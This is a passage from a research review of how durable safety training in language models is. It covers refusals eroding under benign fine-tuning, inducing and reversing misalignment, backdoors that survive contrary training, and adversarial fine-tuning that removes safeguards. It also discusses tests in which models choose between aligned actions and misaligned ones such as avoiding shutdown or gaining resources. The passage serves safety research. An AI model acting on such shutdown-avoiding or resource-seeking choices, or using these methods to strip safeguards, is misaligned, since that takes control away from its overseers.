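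### Narrow answers fail sooner

The experiment by Huang and colleagues with narrow and varied refusals tested that dependence. Its four sets of safe replies to the HEx-PHI requests were:

- One fixed sentence of refusal for every request.
- A random choice among ten such sentences.
- Replies written by Qwen3-8B.
- The same replies, rewritten in ten styles such as witty, poetic and technical.

Models trained on the more varied sets started with higher safety scores. When compared with other models at equal scores, they also stayed safe longer during further training, whether on unsafe answers or on Alpaca.

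This is good evidence that narrowness matters, since the requests and base models were the same throughout, but it has three weaknesses. First, full replies are longer than a one-sentence refusal, so the varied sets also contained more tokens of safety training. Second, the researchers trained and tested on the same requests, so the experiment measures how long practiced refusals last, not how well refusals of new requests survive. Third, they use Alpaca to isolate the rebound force, reasoning that unrelated data barely push the model in either direction. But in the full formula the same kernel multiplies both forces, so if unrelated prompts have little connection to harmful ones, the rebound force should shrink too. The damage from Alpaca therefore implies that its prompts do interact with harmful requests, as in the interference explanation.

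### Reversal in both directions

The theory treats aligned and unaligned behavior alike, so misalignment should be as easy to reverse as alignment. Huang and colleagues trained three base models on 8,192 examples of wrong or harmful advice, which made them give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A few training steps on correct advice brought the rate of misaligned answers back down. The misalignment test had only 44 prompts, so its figures are noisy, but the drop was large and occurred in every model.

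An opposing round of fine-tuning can therefore remove whatever a brief round adds, whether the behavior is good or bad. This result doesn't favor the force account over elasticity, though, because an elastic pull toward the pretrained state would also return a misaligned model to normal.

A further experiment does separate them. The researchers trained models in one direction for between 128 and 1,024 steps, reversed them until their scores matched the original baseline, and then repeated the first round of training. For safety and film-review sentiment, they accepted a match only if the scores differed by less than half a percentage point. Models with a longer first round relearned faster in the third, even though all started that round with the same behavior. If reversal had returned the models to their original state, the length of the first round should have made no difference.

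The models' probabilities also retained a trace of the first round of training. In one Gemma run, the base model gave the original safe replies a log-probability per token of −1.376. The reversed models gave them −1.152 when the first round had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 when it had lasted 1,024. After the longer first round, the typical token was about 40% more probable than under the base model. Part of that gap probably reflects familiarity with the subject, because the base model had trained on neither the safe nor the unsafe replies. A fairer baseline would be a model trained only on the reversing data.

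Huang and colleagues found faster relearning, while Zhang and colleagues found that misaligning and realigning a model became slightly less effective with each round. These findings seem to conflict, but both could hold, because Huang and colleagues compared speeds from a matched start and Zhang and colleagues compared results after fixed amounts of training. Relearning also has a drawback, because a model that has been misaligned and then repaired may look normal but take only a few steps to misalign again.

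### Narrow facts that last

Huang and colleagues describe several limits of their theory. It assumes that the kernel keeps roughly the same relative structure during training, which earlier work supports for short fine-tuning runs. Their two-force formula covers only supervised fine-tuning, but developers also use preference training and reinforcement learning to make assistants safe. They also say the kernel description doesn't capture pretraining, when the network's internal structure is still forming.

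The last limit matters most here, because the simplified formula gives the wrong result for pretrained knowledge. The capital of France has one correct name, so nearly all the probability of a correct answer falls on one token and N₊ is close to 1, the narrowest a behavior can be. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time and spreads its errors over ten tokens, the rebound force is −0.89, the same as for a refusal with one fixed opening. Yet models keep most facts through post-training and benign fine-tuning.

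The difference must come from how strongly new examples affect old ones, which the identity kernel leaves out. An ordinary request for help probably has more in common with a request for malware than with a question about France. Overlap with the later data would then determine whether there is much interaction, and narrowness would determine how much damage the interaction does. On this reading, narrowness works together with interference and can't replace it as an explanation.

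Backdoors support the same conclusion, since they can survive contrary training. A behavior confined to contexts that later data never resemble may be more durable because it is narrow. Narrow behaviors are fragile when they consist of a small set of responses in contexts that resemble everyday use, as refusals do.

The wrapper finding also doesn't explain by itself why pretraining lasts. It shows that fine-tuning often leaves earlier abilities in place, but only at learning rates far below those of pretraining, and some abilities did change at the higher fine-tuning rate. Pretrained knowledge may last partly because developers train so gently afterwards. Narrow training can also happen at any stage. A developer could put ten thousand identical refusals into pretraining or teach varied, well-reasoned ones at the end, and the narrowness explanation predicts that the late, varied refusals would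 last longer.

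## Experiments that change when the material is learned

Most comparisons of early and late learning use different material for each, such as school science learned in pretraining and refusals learned in post-training. A few groups have instead trained models from scratch and moved one kind of material to a different point in training. None of them kept both the material and its quantity the same, but their experiments come closer to a fair test than any comparison of finished models.

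In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) built human preferences into pretraining. Their models, which had about 100 million parameters, were less toxic than models that learned the preferences in fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web text to explain why it was dangerous, and added refusals to the pretraining data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made models much more robust to a round of benign fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues used the safety material from the start of pretraining, so their result can't separate the effect of its timing from the effect of having more of it.

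### Documents about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues varied the AI-related text in the training data of four 6.9-billion-parameter models. For the first, about 1% of the pretraining and midtraining tokens came from synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. For the second, the same share described AI systems that behave badly. The third was trained on ordinary web text, and the fourth on web text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI. All four then received identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

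The test put each model in a scenario with two possible actions, one aligned and the other misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The score is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions, while the rest had no matching documents. Before post-training, the scores were:

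| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had as strong an effect on questions they didn't cover as on those they did, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. After post-training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, this model still chose the misaligned action on only 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

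The disposition therefore survived post-training, but that training barely opposed it. The safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the test concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behavior. For this disposition, post-training was closer to benign fine-tuning than to training against it. The researchers also suspect the mismatch between the safety examples and the test explains why the model's misalignment rose slightly during post-training.

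Two further experiments tested the disposition under other kinds of training. It persisted through harmless fine-tuning, a result that also counts against elasticity. But it did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly unsafe data starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Refusals often weaken even under harmless data, so the documents may have taught something more durable than a typical refusal. But the disposition and refusals differ in content as well as in when the model learned them, so the difference in durability can't be attributed to timing alone.

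The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended post-training less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary web text, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behavior may represent it more clearly, which could make it easier for post-training to target. But this model's misalignment had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that. When they added misaligned documents only late in base training, some of the resulting models did stay more misaligned after post-training, so starting earlier didn't make the misalignment more durable.

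Each condition had only one pretraining run, which took about 20,000 GPU hours, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. The model trained on the documents throughout also received its data in a different order from the baseline. Post-training included no reinforcement learning. The models were tested on choices between two written options, which are less informative than their behavior over a long task.

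### The same documents added late

Tice and colleagues also trained models on the documents only near the end of base training. They trained one group on about 500 million tokens of the documents during midtraining, roughly the last 9% of base training. They trained another group on the same 500 million tokens in an additional stage after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of replayed midtraining data. That stage was at most the last 1% of base training.

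The table shows base models whose other data contained little discussion of AI:

| When the model read documents about aligned AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Throughout base training | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Midtraining only | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| After midtraining only | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The late documents worked slightly better than documents spread throughout, although there were about eleven times fewer of them. After post-training, the order reversed. Among models with ordinary web data, the one with documents throughout made the misaligned choice 13.2% of the time, and the one with documents only after midtraining did so 15.2% of the time. (These rates probably come from tests without the system prompt, since the first of these models scored 9% with it.)

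The reversal may mean that late learning wears off faster. With ordinary web data, the model that read the documents throughout had a rate of 9.2% before post-training, so it lost about 4 points. The model that read them last started lower, so it must have lost at least 6, if the rates before and after come from the same questions. But the two losses differ by a couple of points, each comes from a single training run, and the model with the smaller loss had also read far more documents.

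Timing and amount changed together in this comparison. The late position may have made up for the smaller amount, or 500 million tokens may have been enough at any point, with the other 5 billion adding little. The second explanation has some support, because misalignment usually reached its final level early in midtraining, when the model had read only a fraction of that stage's documents. Comparing midtraining with the stage after it holds the amount constant, since both used the same 500 million tokens. This comparison shows little difference in the base models, but both stages come late in training.

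Content made a bigger difference than either timing or amount. In another experiment, the researchers used 881 million tokens of fiction in midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. This was much less effective than the 500 million tokens of documents about specific high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, and that lessons from low-stakes fiction may be hard for a model of this size to apply to dangerous situations.

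### Safety data from four starting points

Sam and colleagues asked when safety material should enter pretraining. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, using data that Maini and colleagues had prepared. Some of the data was harmful web pages rewritten with context and warnings. The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request. One set of models also learned to predict a special marker inserted at random points in harmful text.

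One model received this material from the start of pretraining, others received it after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one never received it. Each model trained only on text rated safe until the material was introduced. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, followed by one pass of benign fine-tuning on grade-school math problems.

Under ordinary sampling, the models that started receiving the material at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. The base model that never received it was the least safe. The differences were clearest after the mathematics training, which suggests that timing affected how well safety lasted, not just how safe the models were initially. Sam and colleagues give the best starting point at this stage as about 20% in their results, 0% or 20% in the figure caption, and 20% to 60% in the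 abstract, so only 20% is consistent with all three.

The best time to introduce the material was different with SafeBeam, a search method that generates ten continuations in parallel and discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the special marker. With SafeBeam, the model that had the material from the start was the safest after the mathematics training. The marker only helps if the model has learned to associate it reliably with harmful text, and starting early gives the model more training examples of that association.

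A later start also meant less safety material. The training mix included the material for all 600 billion tokens in one model, the last 480 billion in another, and the last 240 billion in a third. If only the amount mattered, the earliest start should always have been the safest, but under ordinary sampling it wasn't. Sam and colleagues use this to argue that timing matters beyond quantity. The result refutes the simple claim that more is better, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of timing, because a late start could have a large advantage that the smaller amount of material partly hides.

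The model that never received the material is the closest to a normal assistant, since it learned refusals only in post-training. But unlike the others, it missed both the early refusals and, because its pretraining text had been rated safe, nearly all descriptions of harmful things. It may comply with dangerous requests partly because it doesn't recognize them as dangerous, so its weakness can't be attributed entirely to learning refusals late.

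The researchers suggest that safety lessons introduced too early may produce shallow rules of thumb, while a model that already understands language can build the lessons into what it knows, but they did not test this. They found that a simple linear classifier could more easily separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal states when the lessons started earlier, especially when the data included the marker. So the models whose internal states separated safe from harmful text most clearly were not the ones that behaved most safely under ordinary sampling.

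The models had similar general ability, averaging between 35.6% and 37.2% on seven standard tests. As in the previous study, each condition seems to have used a single pretraining run. The variation reported for ordinary sampling comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

### Knowledge a model never had

Removing material from pretraining data produces some of the most durable safeguards on record. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with or without text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8% to 9% of all documents. They replaced the removed documents so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

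The main test used questions about potentially dangerous biology, excluding any that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model answered 43.2% correctly and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted substantially. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles the model's internal states when it processes dangerous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as models protected by such post-training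 methods.

They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, which contained none of the dangerous material. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Harmless training is known to undo safeguards added late. The models had the same architecture and number of pretraining tokens, but differed in whether they had ever learned the material. The safeguards were also very different, since filtering withheld data and circuit breaking trained the model to disrupt its own processing.

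### Why ignorance is different from a disposition

Filtering doesn't teach the model anything, so the 10,000 steps measure how long a model takes to learn a subject for the first time. The durability of a refusal measures how long it takes to override something the model has already learned. These results therefore don't show that pretraining makes learning durable.

These tasks require very different amounts of information. Removing refusals only shifts a model between behaviors it already has, but an attacker who wants a filtered model to explain how to modify a virus has to supply the facts. The weights don't contain them, so no small change can bring them out. Collecting the facts is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets used for their test cost over $200,000 to make.

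The same difference explains the Wikipedia result. Ordinary articles can't teach advanced virology to a model that was never trained on it, but training on them can disrupt a safeguard added late in training that blocks access to virology knowledge the model still contains.

If this is right, filtering should protect much less against bad dispositions, which don't depend on special facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. The filtered model was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

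This supports the distinction, though the evidence is limited. The models that resisted learning biology were four times as large, and the filters removed different kinds of text. "Harmful" text is also much harder to define than text about viruses, so the filter may have missed more of it. O'Brien and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and warn against assuming results from such small models apply to large ones.

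In another of their experiments, the filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They could still read and reason, and nothing had trained them to refuse. The researchers also tried to replace the missing facts with false ones by adding documents with incorrect biology to midtraining, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. On some tests, these documents even raised the models' scores.

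### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond withholding material and trained models against it during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After removing the most medical 20% of the training text, they pretrained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text:

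θ ← θ + cη ∇L(θ; medical text)

The plus sign reverses the usual gradient step, and c sets the size of the reversed step relative to an ordinary one. This method, gradient ascent, increased pretraining compute by about 2%.

To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. This is close to the definition of durability used here. They also searched for the attacker's best learning rate against each model. As a post-training comparison, they applied Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to the filtered model. RMU pushes the model's internal states on medical text toward a random direction, and it used as many medical tokens as the suppression steps had.

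| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering and suppression during pretraining | Suppression relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

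In the largest model, suppression during pretraining took 20 times as much fine-tuning to overcome as filtering alone, while RMU took only 1.5 times as much. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, while RMU's hardly changed. Neither method reduced general ability much.

The absolute numbers are small. The largest model's 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of its pretraining data, or roughly 51 of the attacker's steps. Filtering alone lasted fewer than three steps. O'Brien and colleagues found resistance over thousands of steps, but they measured whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical prose.

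Fine-tuning can lower a model's loss on medical papers without teaching it much medicine. Before fine-tuning, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. When fine-tuning had brought its PubMed loss level with the unfiltered model's, the gap on the questions was still 1.54. The model had probably picked up the style and vocabulary of medical papers. The figure of 20 times is therefore a ratio between two short attacks, and it doesn't mean that medical knowledge took 20 times as long to acquire.

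### Separating timing from method

RMU and gradient ascent have different objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate timing. Glarou and Jaggi also tried gradient ascent after pretraining, on the 521-million-parameter model and the same medical documents. Gradient ascent at that stage required 1.04 to 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, depending on the optimizer. Suppression during pretraining required 13.5 times as much, so the choice of objective doesn't explain the large gap.

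Suppression after pretraining also differed from suppression during pretraining in using a penalty on changes to the model's predictions on general text, instead of ordinary steps between the suppression steps. It also suppressed medicine much less. Before the attack, it had raised the PubMed loss by about 0.5 over the unfiltered model, compared with 11.1 for suppression during pretraining, so the attacker had far less to undo.

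But the depth of the initial suppression can't fully explain the resistance. Glarou and Jaggi normally gave the optimizer separate running averages of past gradients for ordinary and suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared one set of averages in a 113-million-parameter model, PubMed loss initially rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but resistance stayed about the same, at 1.62 times that of filtering alone instead of 1.66. Most of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack.

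The version with separate averages is also roughly comparable to gradient ascent after pretraining. Its initial rise of 0.47 was almost the same, yet it was more resistant (1.66 times against about 1.05). The late method was tested on a larger model, which should have favored it if larger models are generally more resistant. Suppression during pretraining therefore seems to have an advantage even when the initial effect is equally shallow.

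Suppression during pretraining may last longer because it is interleaved with ordinary training, not because it happens early. Ordinary training between suppression steps can undo the parts of the suppression that conflict with it, so the parts that accumulate may be those that can withstand further training. To test this, researchers could continue ordinary pretraining on a finished base model with suppression steps mixed in. If the suppression were as durable as when it is applied early, interleaving would matter more than the stage of training.

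The experiment on starting times points the same way. Glarou and Jaggi began suppression at the start, after 20% or after 60% of pretraining. They kept the number of suppression steps fixed by spacing them more closely after a late start, and adjusted their strength so that the models had similar general ability. The table shows resistance relative to filtering alone:

| Model size | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
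|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 times | 3.01 times | 3.67 times |
| 224 million | 4.07 times | 6.11 times | 6.78 times |
| 521 million | 13.53 times | not tested | 16.01 times |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every size. Closer spacing doesn't explain this, because using it from the beginning in the smallest model gave only 2.77 times, even with more suppression steps in total. A larger dose doesn't explain it either, because the steps after a late start were smaller. The researchers used a lower multiplier for them, and the learning rate had already begun to fall.

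In the 521-million-parameter model, however, the late start raised the loss on biology questions by 1.02, compared with 0.70 for a start at 0%. Some of the additional resistance might therefore reflect broader damage to related knowledge, which the attacker also has to repair. The researchers suggest that early in pretraining a model has not yet separated medicine from its other knowledge, so suppression disrupts features that many subjects share.

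Each model was pretrained once, and the main comparisons repeated the attack three times. The experiments tested knowledge, so the results may not carry over to refusals or values. However, like post-training and unlike filtering, suppression actively trains the model to behave in a certain way on certain text. These experiments show that such training can be much more durable when it happens alongside pretraining than after it.

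### No model learned the material only early

In all of these timing experiments, the added material continued until the end of base training. Tice and colleagues trained one model on documents throughout, including during midtraining. Sam and colleagues kept their safety material in the mix to the last token, and Glarou and Jaggi kept suppressing medicine until pretraining ended. A model with an early start had therefore also trained on the material recently, so its durability can't be attributed to the early start.

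This is a reasonable imitation of ordinary pretraining, where common facts and grammar also keep appearing until the end. But it doesn't show whether pretrained abilities last because the model learned them early, trained on them over a long period, or trained on them mixed with everything else.

Training a model on the material only early would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could put the 500 million tokens of documents about aligned AI into the first tenth of pretraining and leave them out afterwards. If the disposition faded before post-training began, learning it early would not be enough to protect it. If some of it remained, researchers could adjust the number of documents until the model scored the same as one trained on them late, then give both models the same further training.

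That further training would have to push against the disposition, since harmless fine-tuning had so little effect on Tice and colleagues' models. The comparison also needs a model trained on the documents after post-training. In the existing experiments, even the latest documents came before post-training, so no one has yet compared the same documents on both sides of the boundary where durability is supposed to change.
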